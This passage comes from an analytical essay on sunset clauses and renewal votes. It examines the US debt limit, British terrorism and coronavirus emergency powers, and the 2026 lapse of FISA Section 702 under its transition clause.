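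Secrecy also made a breach more dangerous. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, said on the 2011 call that banks had asked whether to prepare and that he could give them little guidance. The firms that settle Treasury trades had tried to plan together without knowing which payments would arrive, and their systems had no procedure for late payments.

The dispute resumed within days of the 2023 deal, when a House committee considered a bill requiring regulators to hand over contingency plans for delayed payments on Treasury securities. Public Citizen (2023), a consumer advocacy group, objected that the majority wanted to inspect the tools that the Treasury could use in "the next hostage crisis". Publishing such plans gives banks time to prepare, but it also makes the threat of default easier to use.

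### Whether the limit is worth having

Defenders of the limit say that it makes Congress face the debt. The National Taxpayers Union calls reaching it "a wake-up call" and wants each increase paired with spending restraint. Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, also argued for this pairing in The Washington Times (2025). The defenders' best evidence is the 2011 law, whose caps were worth far more than even the higher estimate of what the standoff cost. The CRFB accepted that comparison but called the cost unnecessary, because Congress could have reached the same solution much sooner.

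GAO thinks the limit creates a needless risk of default and wants Congress to replace it. A committee of market participants that advises the Treasury on borrowing agreed in April 2025, finding many harms and no clear benefit. GAO has described three replacements:

- Congress would set the limit in its annual budget resolution, together with its plans for spending and taxes.
- The administration could raise the limit unless Congress passed a motion of disapproval.
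- The administration could borrow whatever it needed to carry out the laws that Congress had passed.

Under the 2011 law, part of the debt limit increase took effect unless Congress voted to disapprove it. The president could veto that vote, so blocking the increase would have taken two-thirds of both houses. This approach removes most of the risk of default, but also most of the bargaining power that comes from threatening to block an increase.

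I find GAO's case stronger. The limit helped produce savings in 2011 and 2023 but almost none in 2013, and in 2025 it helped pass a law that increased deficits. A deadline pressures members to pass whatever bill raises the limit, whether or not that bill saves money. Defenders of the limit can fairly reply that Congress has few other occasions when it must vote on the debt.

Avoiding default in all thirteen impasses does not show that the risk is small. Even if each impasse had carried a 5 percent chance of default, the chance of getting through all thirteen would have been about 51 percent.

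### Why a delegate's mandate is different

Neither side in these standoffs wanted default, and everyone expected Congress to act in the end. They fought over what the side asking for an increase would have to give in return. The harm from default does not determine those concessions by itself. Boehner and Obama faced much the same threat in 2011 and 2013, but Boehner won ten years of spending caps in 2011 and next to nothing in 2013, when Obama refused to negotiate. As with aid to Syria, the side that seemed more willing to risk a lapse had the advantage.

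The debt limit differs from a power given to a delegate, such as a surveillance agency, in ways that affect what lessons can be drawn from it. A legislature can coherently decide that it no longer wants the surveillance, but refusing to raise the debt limit amounts to ordering spending, declining to tax for it and also forbidding the borrowing, which is contradictory. The vote on the limit also does not review the Treasury's work. Nobody proposes to give the job of borrowing to another agency, and an extra year of preparation would not produce a substitute for the government's credit.

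A debt ceiling standoff also differs in that the concessions go to legislators or the president, so the Treasury does not gain wider powers the way an agency renewing its own mandate might.

Congress could abolish the debt limit and still control the debt through its votes on taxes and spending. But if it removed the expiry date from a surveillance power, the agency would no longer need Congress's consent to keep using it.

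## Telling a real renewal vote from a formality: British emergency powers

British governments have asked Parliament to renew emergency powers dozens of times since 1974, and Parliament has almost always agreed. Five checks help to show whether members were really deciding anything:

- How much time did they have to debate, and could the government have given them more?
- How many members came, and how many spoke?
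- Could they remove or change one power, or only accept or reject all of them together?
- Did anyone independent of the government report on how the powers had worked, early enough for members to read it?
- Has any renewal narrowed a power or dropped one?

Debate length and attendance are the easiest signs to count but the weakest evidence, since a short debate in an empty chamber may only mean that nobody disagrees. The right to amend matters more, because members who can only accept or reject a text give its drafter the agenda-setting advantage that Romer and Rosenthal described. The best sign of a real choice is that a power shrank at renewal, provided that the vote, and not a court ruling or an election, caused the reduction.

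Most British terrorism powers with an expiry date continue only if a minister puts an order before Parliament and both Houses approve it. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* contrasts this with a weaker procedure in which an order takes effect unless one House objects. Either way, members cannot normally amend the order.

### The Prevention of Terrorism Acts, 1974 to 2000

Parliament passed the first Prevention of Terrorism Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It let police hold a suspect for seven days without charge and let ministers order people to stay out of Great Britain, a power called exclusion. Yearly renewal votes continued until 2000 under rules that changed with each new Act, so Quill Project's archive entry *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill* oversimplifies when it states that a Conservative government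 made the Act permanent in 1988.

| Act | How often Parliament had to renew it | Final end date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Every six months | None |
| 1976 | Every year | None |
| 1984 | Every year | After five years |
| 1989 | Every year, in whole or in part | None |

The 1984 Act had the toughest rule, since after five years ministers would need a new bill, which members could amend line by line. The 1989 Act removed that limit. In Hansard's *Prevention of Terrorism*, part of the official record of debates, a minister explained beforehand that renewal "in whole or in part" would make it possible to drop provisions that no longer seemed necessary. But ministers write the renewal order, so they would choose what to drop, and members would still get only a single yes-or-no vote.

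The debates were often late and short. The 1985 debate started at 10 pm (Hansard, 1985) and the 1986 debate at 10.29 pm (Hansard, 1986). Each takes up 22 or 23 columns, compared with 45 for the 1993 debate (Hansard, 1993). In 1981 the opposition moved its own motion for a review of the law, and Labour MP Clive Soley congratulated his colleague Roy Hattersley on getting the House "far more time" than before (Hansard, *Prevention of Terrorism*, 1981).

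Members did get independent evidence from reviews of the law by Lord Shackleton in 1978, Lord Jellicoe in 1982–83 and Lord Colville later in the 1980s. But governments limited the scope of these reviews. The terms of reference for Shackleton and Jellicoe, which the home secretary read to Parliament (Hansard, *Prevention of Terrorism*), began by "accepting the continued need for legislation against terrorism". The two reviewers could assess how the powers worked and how they affected people's liberties, but were not asked to consider whether the country needed such a law at all.

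Labour, whose own government had introduced the 1974 Act, abstained in 1982 and then opposed renewal for years. The Commons voted for renewal by 217 to 129 in 1983, according to Hansard's *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (1983), and by 303 to 138 in 1991, according to Statewatch's *PTA debate [1991] (1)* (1991). Neither vote removed a power. The home secretary had "no hesitation" in asking to renew every power for another year (Hansard, 1990). When Labour offered all-party talks in 1991, the next home secretary, Kenneth Baker, rejected them. A year later, Baker called yearly reconsideration "absolutely right" and in the same speech mocked Labour for its embarrassment over the coming vote (Hansard, 1992).

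The powers survived even a defeat in court. Four men whom police had held under the Act took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in November 1988 that their detention had breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The government kept the seven-day limit by formally opting out of the relevant obligation.

By 1996 Labour's leaders had become less willing to resist. The government announced extra police powers on a Monday and rushed them through the Commons the next day. Anderson recounts in *Taking Liberties* that Labour did not oppose them, although 30 of its MPs voted against the timetable.

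The clearest case of a power dropped at renewal came in March 1998, when the new Labour government renewed the Prevention of Terrorism Act without the power of exclusion. The IRA had been on ceasefire since the previous July, so ministers had less use for the power. But a minister defended renewing emergency powers for Northern Ireland that Labour members had voted against in opposition, in a speech preserved in the Quill Project archive. The Terrorism Act 2000 then replaced the Prevention of Terrorism Acts with permanent law.

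### Detention without trial and control orders

After September 11, Parliament let ministers indefinitely detain foreign terrorism suspects whom they could not deport. Both Houses had to approve the power every year. Four peers spoke in the 2003 Lords debate on renewing it, including the minister who had proposed the renewal, according to Jessie Blackbourn, a legal researcher at Oxford, in PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). She adds that Commons debates on such renewals were typically limited to 90 minutes, and that members spent much of that time complaining that it was too short.

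*Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law* (Forcese, 2008) describes another feature of the 2001 Act, an unusually strong rule on evidence. A committee of seven privy counsellors, mostly senior politicians, had to review the Act within two years. Any section the committee specified would expire six months after its report reached Parliament, unless both Houses had debated the report. In 2003 the committee specified the whole Act, so that Parliament would have to reconsider all of it, and urged the repeal of indefinite detention. Ministers published a defense of the law, and both Houses debated the report. The debates were enough to keep the whole Act in force, because the rule required only that they be held, whatever the outcome.

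Indefinite detention ended because of a court ruling, and the expiry date helped only after that ruling. In December 2004 the law lords, then Britain's highest court, declared the power incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The declaration did not strike down the law, so ministers could have kept using the power. But the yearly renewal was due in March 2005, and they would have had to ask both Houses to extend a power the law lords had just condemned. Parliament passed a replacement days before the deadline.

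The replacement, the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, created control orders, which placed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. They needed yearly renewal too. Only 13 MPs attended the first renewal debate, in 2006, although they had evidence from Lord Carlile, an independent reviewer who reported regularly on terrorism law. Forcese calls his reports a key source for parliamentarians.

The Lords came closer than the Commons to refusing renewal. By convention peers do not vote down orders, but a motion against renewal lost by 135 votes to 48 in 2009, and another lost by 57 to 49 in 2010. The Commons voted for renewal in 2010 by 206 to 85, according to UK Parliament's *Commons renews control orders under 2005 Terrorism Act* (2010). The Conservatives declined to oppose renewal in 2009. Their spokesman, Crispin Blunt, told the House that control orders damaged British liberty but that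 he would look for alternatives in the hope of being in government by the next renewal, as politics.co.uk reported in *Govt renews control orders*.

His party took office in May 2010, in coalition with the Liberal Democrats, and both parties had promised to change the system. In its first renewal request, in Parallel Parliament's *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (2011), the coalition asked for the time needed to repeal and replace control orders. The renewal ran only to the end of that year. Ministers had decided what would replace the orders before they asked, so Parliament could renew without committing itself to another open-ended series of extensions.

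The new measures, known as TPIMs, were milder than control orders in how long they could last. Ministers could renew a control order any number of times, but the *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011* capped a TPIM at two years unless the person had engaged in new terrorism-related activity. The government also kept a stricter draft bill ready for an emergency, and said in the Home Office's *Report on Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill* (2011) that it hoped Parliament would never need it.

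Parliament would now vote on renewal every five years instead of every year. While the bill was going through, Richard Fuller, a Conservative MP, asked whether the five-yearly review would be more thorough than the "annual on-the-nod review", and the minister said he expected "a considered review". But the renewal in October 2016 received no extra scrutiny. A Commons committee spent 32 minutes on it, and the full House approved the order without debate.

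The powers now run until the end of 13 December 2026. In October, the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) listed a draft order to continue them again. The government named a new independent reviewer of terrorism law on 16 November, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026), so he has less than a month before the deadline.

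### The Coronavirus Act 2020

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Its temporary provisions would expire after two years, and until then the Commons had to vote every six months on a motion that they "should not yet expire". If MPs rejected the motion, ministers had 21 days to end the provisions.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary, proposed the first such motion on 30 September 2020 (text in Parallel Parliament's *Coronavirus Act 2020 (Review of Temporary Provisions) Debate* (2020)). Sixty-two MPs wanted to speak in a 90-minute debate. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2020) records that Hancock told them the House's rules left no choice about the length, and that the Speaker interrupted to say the government could have extended it, "and I would have agreed to it".

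The Speaker had told MPs earlier that day that they faced "a narrow, binary choice". He refused to put any amendment to a vote because he had received professional advice that an amended motion might leave courts to work out what the House had decided. MPs therefore could not use the vote to drop one power and keep another. Voting on each power separately would have required a different Act.

This mattered because the Act combined very different measures. One part gave police and immigration officers power to isolate people who might be infectious, and MPs complained that police had misused it. Another relaxed councils' duties to assess and meet the needs of disabled people. But the Act also allowed courts to hold hearings by video and underpinned the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. Hancock warned that without the motion this financial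 support "would not be legally possible". Labour objected to an "all-or-nothing motion" but said it would not block the renewal. The motion passed by 330 votes to 24, according to the House of Commons record.

Independent evidence about the Act's use was weaker than it had been for control orders. Ministers had to report every two months, but they wrote those reports themselves.

It did better at narrowing the powers. During the September debate, Hancock announced the end of unused powers in England to detain a mental health patient on one doctor's opinion instead of two and to extend the time limits on detention. MPs renewed the rest again in March 2021, by 484 votes to 76, as City AM reported in *MPs vote to extend emergency coronavirus powers for another six months* (2021). That October they renewed the remaining powers without a recorded vote. Ministers ended more provisions during 2021,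 including the power to detain people who might be infectious, and most of the remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022.

### What let the coronavirus powers end

The simplest explanation for ministers giving up the coronavirus powers is that people no longer needed them. The furlough scheme closed in September 2021, and by the following spring most adults had been through several rounds of vaccination. The terrorist threat did not ease in a similar way for most of the period from 1974 to 2000, and ministers did drop the exclusion powers after the IRA ceasefire.

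Ministers also kept a good deal when the Act ended. As Hancock confirmed in the September debate, most of the rules that closed businesses and kept people at home came from the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date. Some of the rebels in March 2021 argued that renewal could lead to more lockdowns, but defeating the government would have left its main power to impose them untouched. Parliament also made wider use of video hearings permanent in separate legislation. Ministers were therefore much better placed without the Act than they would have been with no emergency powers at all, and its expiry is hard to treat as proof that Parliament could have withdrawn the powers that mattered most.

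The power to hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge lapsed in similar conditions. Police had this power from 2006, but only while Parliament kept renewing it. In the 2009 debate Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, complained that she could not support a change with security implications after a "short and incomplete debate", according to the University of Birmingham's account. Two years later the coalition let the power lapse. The maximum fell to 14 days, still long by the standards of ordinary criminal law, and ministers published emergency legislation that could restore 28 days if needed.

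The drafting of the Coronavirus Act also helped, because a six-monthly renewal vote could not extend the powers past the two-year date. Ministers who wanted more time had to make regulations extending particular provisions, for no more than six months at a time, and did so for only a few. Under the Prevention of Terrorism Acts of 1976 and 1989, by contrast, a single order each year could keep all the powers in force indefinitely.

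### Whether a thin debate can still discipline ministers

A defender of sunset clauses can argue that most of their effect comes before the debate, even if a debate attended by thirteen MPs looks like a failure of scrutiny. Ministers who must ask again next year have a reason to drop what they cannot defend and to settle with critics in advance. If this is right, evidence for it would be a concession shortly before a vote, preferably one that ministers had been resisting.

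On 28 September 2020, Lord Robathan, a Conservative peer, moved that the government should let Parliament debate and approve national restrictions before they took effect. The government defeated the motion by 198 votes to 99, with 24 Conservative peers voting for it, according to UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Act 2020* (2020). Conservative MPs were pressing for the same thing, and two days later, hours before the renewal vote, Hancock promised the Commons votes in advance "where possible". Goodfellow (2020), in *MPs vote to renew emergency coronavirus powers*, calls this a climbdown. The Speaker had already ruled out all amendments, so ministers could not have feared losing on one.

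The promise had limited force. In November 2020, MPs voted on the second national lockdown the day before it began, but the third took legal effect in the early hours of 6 January 2021 and they voted on it later that day. The government also gave up little by dropping the mental health powers, since Hancock said he had not been persuaded they were necessary even at the peak.

An older case suggests the same. The National Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained of "almost routine renewal" of the Prevention of Terrorism Acts before 1982. In its newsletter, reproduced in Irish Left Archive's *Prevention of Terrorism Act* (2022), it credited Labour's abstention in the 1982 debate with causing the Jellicoe review. But the home secretary told the House that he had announced the review the previous week. He may have been trying to avoid opposition, which would support the idea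 that a coming vote disciplines ministers beforehand, or he may have wanted a review anyway. The review led to the 1984 Act, which had a five-year limit.

The number of votes against renewal is a poor guide to what ministers give up:

| Commons vote | For | Against | Change linked to the renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1991 | 303 | 138 | None; ministers refused talks |
| Control orders, 2010 | 206 | 85 | None until the government changed |
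| Coronavirus Act, September 2020 | 330 | 24 | Mental health powers dropped, advance votes promised |

Ministers conceded most when the fewest MPs voted against them. In 1991 the opposition was certain to vote no and lose, so ministers had nothing to gain by bargaining. In 2020 the pressure came from ministers' own MPs, and the concession probably kept the number of votes against them low.

The evidence that renewal votes discipline ministers is weakest where nobody threatens to resist renewal. Molloy (2021) argues in *Approach with Caution* that sunset clauses without effective review can help emergency powers become normal, and the 2016 renewal of terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) fits that description. Ministers published the number of people under restrictions an hour and a half before the committee met, and opposition members seemed not to have seen it. Labour's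 speaker began by supporting the order. Richard Arkless, a Scottish National Party MP, said he had expected to hear how well the measures had worked over five years, but that nobody had told the committee.

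## Testing a warning that lapse would be dangerous: Section 702

Officials who want a power renewed usually warn that a lapse would be dangerous. Legislatures then usually renew it, so nobody learns whether the warning was right. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is one of the few exceptions. After years of such warnings, Congress let it lapse on June 12, 2026, so we can now compare the predictions with what is publicly known to have happened.

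### What Section 702 allowed

Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners outside the United States, and required American phone and internet companies to help. Under the older parts of FISA, the government generally needs a court order for each target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 dropped both requirements for foreigners abroad.

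The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure that replaced them. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification, a document explaining how agencies would choose targets, handle the results and search them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose orders are normally secret, could approve it for up to a year. The government then served companies with directives, which are orders to assist, and the agencies picked individual targets without going back to the court.

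Foreign targets talk to Americans, so the agencies collected Americans' messages too. The FBI could search for those messages without a warrant. The FBI's own count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news digest. Critics in both parties want to require a warrant, and that demand was central to the 2024 and 2026 renewal fights.

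Fortune (2024) reported that Merrick Garland, then attorney general, called Section 702 "indispensable" when Congress renewed it in April 2024. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, and it estimates that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025. Officials also credit the program with disrupting possible terrorist acts and helping find the al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahri, whom a US drone strike killed in 2022.

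These figures show that the agencies use the program heavily, but they are a poor measure of the harm a lapse would do. The 60 percent figure counts briefing items that came entirely from Section 702 together with those to which it added one detail, and it does not show how many the agencies could have obtained another way. It also does not show when collection would stop if the law lapsed, which turned out to matter most in 2026.

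### Eighteen years of deadlines

Section 702 replaced a temporary law, the Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007 for 180 days. Congress extended it by 15 days but then could not agree on a successor.

| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| February 16, 2008 | Let the Protect America Act lapse, then passed Section 702 in July |
| End of 2012 | Renewed Section 702 for five years |
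| End of 2017 | Extended it briefly, then renewed it in January 2018 until the end of 2023 |
| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 |
| April 19, 2024 | Renewed it for two years, just after midnight |
| April 20, 2026 | Extended it to April 30 |
| April 30, 2026 | Extended it to June 12 |
| June 12, 2026 | Let it lapse |

The early renewals passed easily. In 2012 the House voted for renewal by 301 to 118 and the Senate by 73 to 23, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2008*. The vote was much closer in 2024, when Congress also changed the law's scope, as it had in 2018. The Press Herald reported that an amendment requiring a warrant to review Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

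The 2024 deadline also produced the most concrete warning before 2026. On the last afternoon, officials heard that two major communications providers planned to stop complying if the law lapsed. The Senate passed the bill 60 to 34 early on April 20, after what *FISA Section 702 Reauthorized for Two Years* (Marquis, 2024) describes as a technical lapse, so the providers' plan was never tested.

### How the law came to lapse in 2026

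The White House and the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees wanted a "clean" renewal, with no changes. The chairmen backed an 18-month term. Senators Ron Wyden and Dick Durbin, both Democrats, wanted more protection for Americans and limits on the government's purchases of personal data. Neither side had won, so Congress passed a ten-day extension. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) describes both positions and the extension.

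Some earlier supporters had changed their minds. Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, had backed renewal but told colleagues that the Trump administration had "badly eroded" the safeguards added in 2024, according to CNN (2026).

On April 30 Congress passed what news reports called a 45-day extension. In return, Wyden obtained a commitment to publish the surveillance court's most recent ruling on the program. In that ruling, a judge had raised concerns about tools agencies used to filter the raw data. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Wyden expected to see the ruling within 15 days.

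McDaniel (2026) recounts in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that by early June, negotiators were moving toward a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, who helps write the certifications under Section 702. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency, had no national security experience, and had started mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump regarded as enemies. Even the Democrats closest to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice.

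The House rejected an extension on June 11, and Senate attempts also failed. Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director that day, but said that Pulte would still serve "for a short while". Both chambers left town, and the law expired at midnight on Friday. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blames Republican leaders, who had refused to allow votes on reforms. EPIC is a privacy group that wanted those reforms, but its complaint and the dispute over Pulte can both explain the result. Because the leaders would not allow amendments, they needed nearly all of the law's usual supporters, and Pulte's appointment drove many of those supporters away.

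Senate Democrats thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal the following week, according to Sledge (2026) in *Senate Democrats Aren’t Happy About Trump’s Spy Law Ultimatum*. Trump then stopped Clayton's confirmation hearing and demanded that Congress attach immigration policies to any extension. Pulte took over on June 19, and Clayton did not get a hearing until mid-July, as ABC News' *Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026) reports. Pulte served only briefly, but the law was still lapsed in early December. Its supporters hoped to restore it through the annual defense bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

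Few of the Democrats whose refusal caused the lapse thought the country should stop collecting foreign intelligence this way. Many had been negotiating to keep the program, and they objected to the person who was about to help run it. They could use the deadline to make that objection without stopping collection, which was going to continue after June 12.

CNN had reported in April that supporters of renewal feared members of Congress would no longer feel pressure to act if they relied on the court's approval instead of passing a law. According to New York Fed employees, the Treasury had a similar worry about the debt limit. The court's approval also reduced the consequences of delay, which may have encouraged Trump to make new demands after the law lapsed.

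### The clause that kept collection lawful

A transition clause keeps existing orders or activities lawful for a time after an authority has lapsed. The one for Section 702 is section 404(b) of the U.S. Congress' *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), and it has several parts:

- Any order, authorization or directive that the government or court has already issued stays in force until its own expiry date.
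- The expired law continues to govern it until that date, or until any lawsuit about it ends, if that is later.
- Companies that obey a surviving directive keep their protection from being sued for doing so.
- The surveillance court can still hear challenges from companies.
- Reports to Congress continue until the attorney general certifies that collection has ended.

The court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). They therefore last until March 17, 2027, 278 days after the law lapsed. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, but the Congressional Research Service, which works for both parties in Congress, reads the clause the same way.

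The length of this cover depended on when the court had last approved a certification. If that was in July 2025, collection would have had to stop about a month after the law lapsed. The government chooses when to apply, so it has some control over how long its authority lasts if Congress refuses to renew the law. Congress had set the date after which the court could approve no more certifications, but collection could continue for up to nearly a year after that date.

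The clause is clearer about work already under way than about a company that receives its first directive after the lapse. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the legal protection might not cover new requests and that some companies could decline them, according to Gulf Times' *A key surveillance law is expiring* (2026). An intelligence program has to add targets all the time, so even a narrow doubt about new requests could gradually make it less useful.

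### Yahoo's challenge to an earlier version

The surveillance court has ruled on a clause like this once. In 2007 the government served Yahoo with directives under the Protect America Act, and Yahoo refused to comply. On November 21 the government asked the court to compel compliance, and the act lapsed while the case was pending.

The act's transition clause was shorter than the current one. It kept directives in force until they expired and provided that the "applicable provisions" of the act would govern the collection. Yahoo accepted that the directives were still in force but argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could no longer enforce them. In *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc*, the judge disagreed, reasoning that the enforcement power was part of the same set of provisions as the directives and so survived with them. Yahoo's reading would also have had a strange result,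 since companies that had never complied would have escaped the court while those that had been complying would have remained subject to it.

The court refused to suspend its order during an appeal, and Yahoo began complying under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo*. The appeals court upheld the order in August 2008 without discussing the effect of the lapse. When Congress wrote the clause for Section 702 that summer, it spelled out the points Yahoo had disputed.

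People on both sides of the 2026 debate cited this case, sometimes inaccurately. The Brennan Center wrote that Yahoo had refused "during a brief lapse", and Bloomberg's *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse* (Reilly and Tiron, 2026) gave a similar account. But the court's opinion shows that Yahoo had refused by November 2007, about three months before the act lapsed. The case is therefore good evidence that a court will enforce an old directive after a lapse, but no evidence about whether a lapse makes companies more likely to refuse.

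It also doesn't show that enforcement is quick. The court took about five months to rule, partly because the government changed its certifications without properly informing the judge. The law now gives the court 30 days to resolve such a challenge, and Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told McDaniel that the court would probably need less. A company that defies a valid directive risks a fine of at least $250,000 a day. These rules make a long refusal unlikely, but a large company could still create a gap of a few weeks.

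### The warnings and what followed

In 2008 the warnings were at least partly right. The Department of Justice's *Protect America Alert* (2008) quotes Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, as saying just after the lapse that the country was in "increased danger" and that the danger would keep growing. On February 22, six days after the lapse, McConnell and the attorney general wrote to the House that the government had "lost intelligence information this past week" because some companies had reduced their cooperation (Department of Justice, 2008).

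That evening, after sending the letter, they learned that the companies would resume new surveillance under existing directives, "at least for now", according to a follow-up statement from the Department of Justice. By the government's own account, the worst of the disruption lasted about a week, and negotiation ended it months before Congress passed a new law. The letter alone would be weak evidence, because its writers wanted a bill passed. But the follow-up statement weakened their case, which makes the whole account easier to believe.

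Common Dreams (2008) reported that former intelligence officials disputed the administration's warnings in a letter to McConnell. They wrote that the agencies still had the tools to follow new targets and that existing surveillance was authorized for up to a year. They had read the law correctly but apparently underestimated how nervous some companies would be about relying on it.

There were two kinds of warning in 2026. The stronger one was that the program would stop. A Republican source told CNN in April that it would be "going dark" after the deadline. This was wrong, as collection continued after June 12. The advocacy group Demand Progress points out that the Justice Department had already conceded, in a written statement to Congress in April 2024, that collection would continue under existing court orders.

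The more careful warning was that companies might hesitate. Glenn Gerstell, the National Security Agency's former top lawyer, told Bloomberg that some might insist on a court order or respond slowly, and that nobody knew whether they would. He told McDaniel that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk" but that accepting any risk was irresponsible when Congress could easily avoid it. This view has held up better. On June 17 Warner said that companies were cooperating "so far". T-Mobile said only that it reviewed each request carefully and provided what the law required.

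No public account from the following months describes a company refusing. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) and the December news digest both describe collection as authorized until March. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that further delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. Accounts of the letter mention no intelligence already lost.

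The absence of a known disaster is weak evidence that the lapse was harmless. Officials had named that summer's soccer World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary as reasons for concern, but agencies prepare for such events months or years ahead, and they still had the program. In June, the FBI arrested several people over a planned attack on a martial arts event at the White House, but the arrests followed a tip from a suspect's relative, so they are not evidence of how well surveillance was working.

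### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot check whether companies are now complying with directives. The court sealed the Yahoo case, and Yahoo did not ask it to publish the records until June 2013, more than five years after the ruling.

The court's March 2026 ruling is also still secret. Wyden had expected it to be published within 15 days, but it was not. In September the government missed a legal deadline for declassifying it, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). Congress has therefore been arguing about whether to restore the program while the public cannot read the latest judgment on how it works.

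Secrecy can hide lost intelligence as well as abuses. An agency that missed a message because a company delayed its response might not know what it had missed, and if it did, it might not want to tell the target. This makes it hard for officials who are telling the truth to support their warnings with evidence.

Still, officials have declassified this kind of information when it helped them, as they did within a week in 2008. Their silence about specific losses in 2026 is therefore some evidence that no serious loss occurred. If someone initially puts the chance of a serious loss at 20 percent and thinks officials would have publicized one 60 percent of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 9 percent (0.08 ÷ 0.88). Someone who thinks officials would almost never disclose such a loss should hardly change their estimate.

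### Questions to put to any warning

A legislator who hears that a lapse would be dangerous can ask four questions, and the answers for Section 702 show how much those questions can clarify.

| Question | June 12, 2026 | March 17, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | The court's power to approve new certifications | Collection under the existing certifications |
| On which day? | The day the law lapses | 278 days later |
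| Under which clause? | The repeal provision, softened by the transition clause | The expiry date of the certifications |
| What covers the gap? | The existing certifications and directives | Mainly individual court orders |

The answer to "What stops?" should be a list of activities. "Section 702" or "our ability to protect the country" is too vague, because an expiring law often supports several kinds of work that end at different times. The official should separate work that continues from work that cannot start. For example, a lapse of Section 702 may affect adding a target under an old directive differently from serving a directive on a new company.

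The date when collection would end matters because it determines how long members can negotiate. Members who believed it would end on June 12 had reason to accept almost any renewal text that week, while those who knew it could continue until March had nine more months. They still had to allow for the possibility that some companies would hesitate sooner.

Asking for the transition clause gives members without security clearance something they can check. Much of the case for Section 702 is secret, but the clause and most of the Yahoo opinion are public, so staff could have tested the "going dark" claim in an afternoon. Members should also ask whether the clause depends on anyone's cooperation, who could refuse, and how quickly a court could respond. Those questions would have brought out Gerstell's more careful warning.

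The last question, what else would cover the gap, is the hardest to answer in public. On June 6 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose, find other ways to collect intelligence on them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. These were the right requests, but the senators made them six days before the deadline, and the law had been coming up for renewal since 2012. A legislature could require the same list a year before the deadline and read it in closed session.

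Answering these questions cannot settle whether the power is worth having. Someone might conclude that a lapse would be harmless for nine months and still want Congress to renew the law at once, as Gerstell did. Someone else might accept that a lapse would do harm but think that warrantless searches of Americans' messages do more harm.

### Why full withdrawal remains untested

Congress let the legal authority lapse in June 2026, but the agencies kept running the program under approvals they already had. The lapse is therefore poor evidence of what the country would lose without the program, though it is good evidence about the transition clause. Opponents of Section 702 cannot fairly cite the quiet months since June as proof that it is unnecessary.

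Once the certifications expire in March 2027, the government will generally have to return to individual court orders. Seeking one for each of the 349,823 targets it had in 2025 would mean filing about 960 applications a day for a year. Many would fail, because the court generally has to find that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and many foreigners who can lawfully be targeted under Section 702 are neither. The attorney general can approve some surveillance without a court order, but mainly of channels that only foreign powers use. The agencies would therefore have to choose which targets to keep. How much intelligence they lost would depend on how many of the others they could follow by different means.

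## What happened when other authorities were allowed to lapse

Several earlier lapses took powers away, unlike the lapse of Section 702. The best-documented case involves three surveillance powers that grew out of the USA PATRIOT Act. Congress let them expire for a day in 2015, then let them expire again in 2020 and never revived them.

### Fifteen years of Patriot Act deadlines

Section 215 of the act let the FBI seek a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a national security investigation, such as a company's customer records. The roving wiretap power let agents keep listening to a target who switched phones, without naming every phone company in advance. The "lone wolf" power, which Congress added in 2004, allowed surveillance of a foreigner suspected of international terrorism without evidence tying that person to a foreign group or government.

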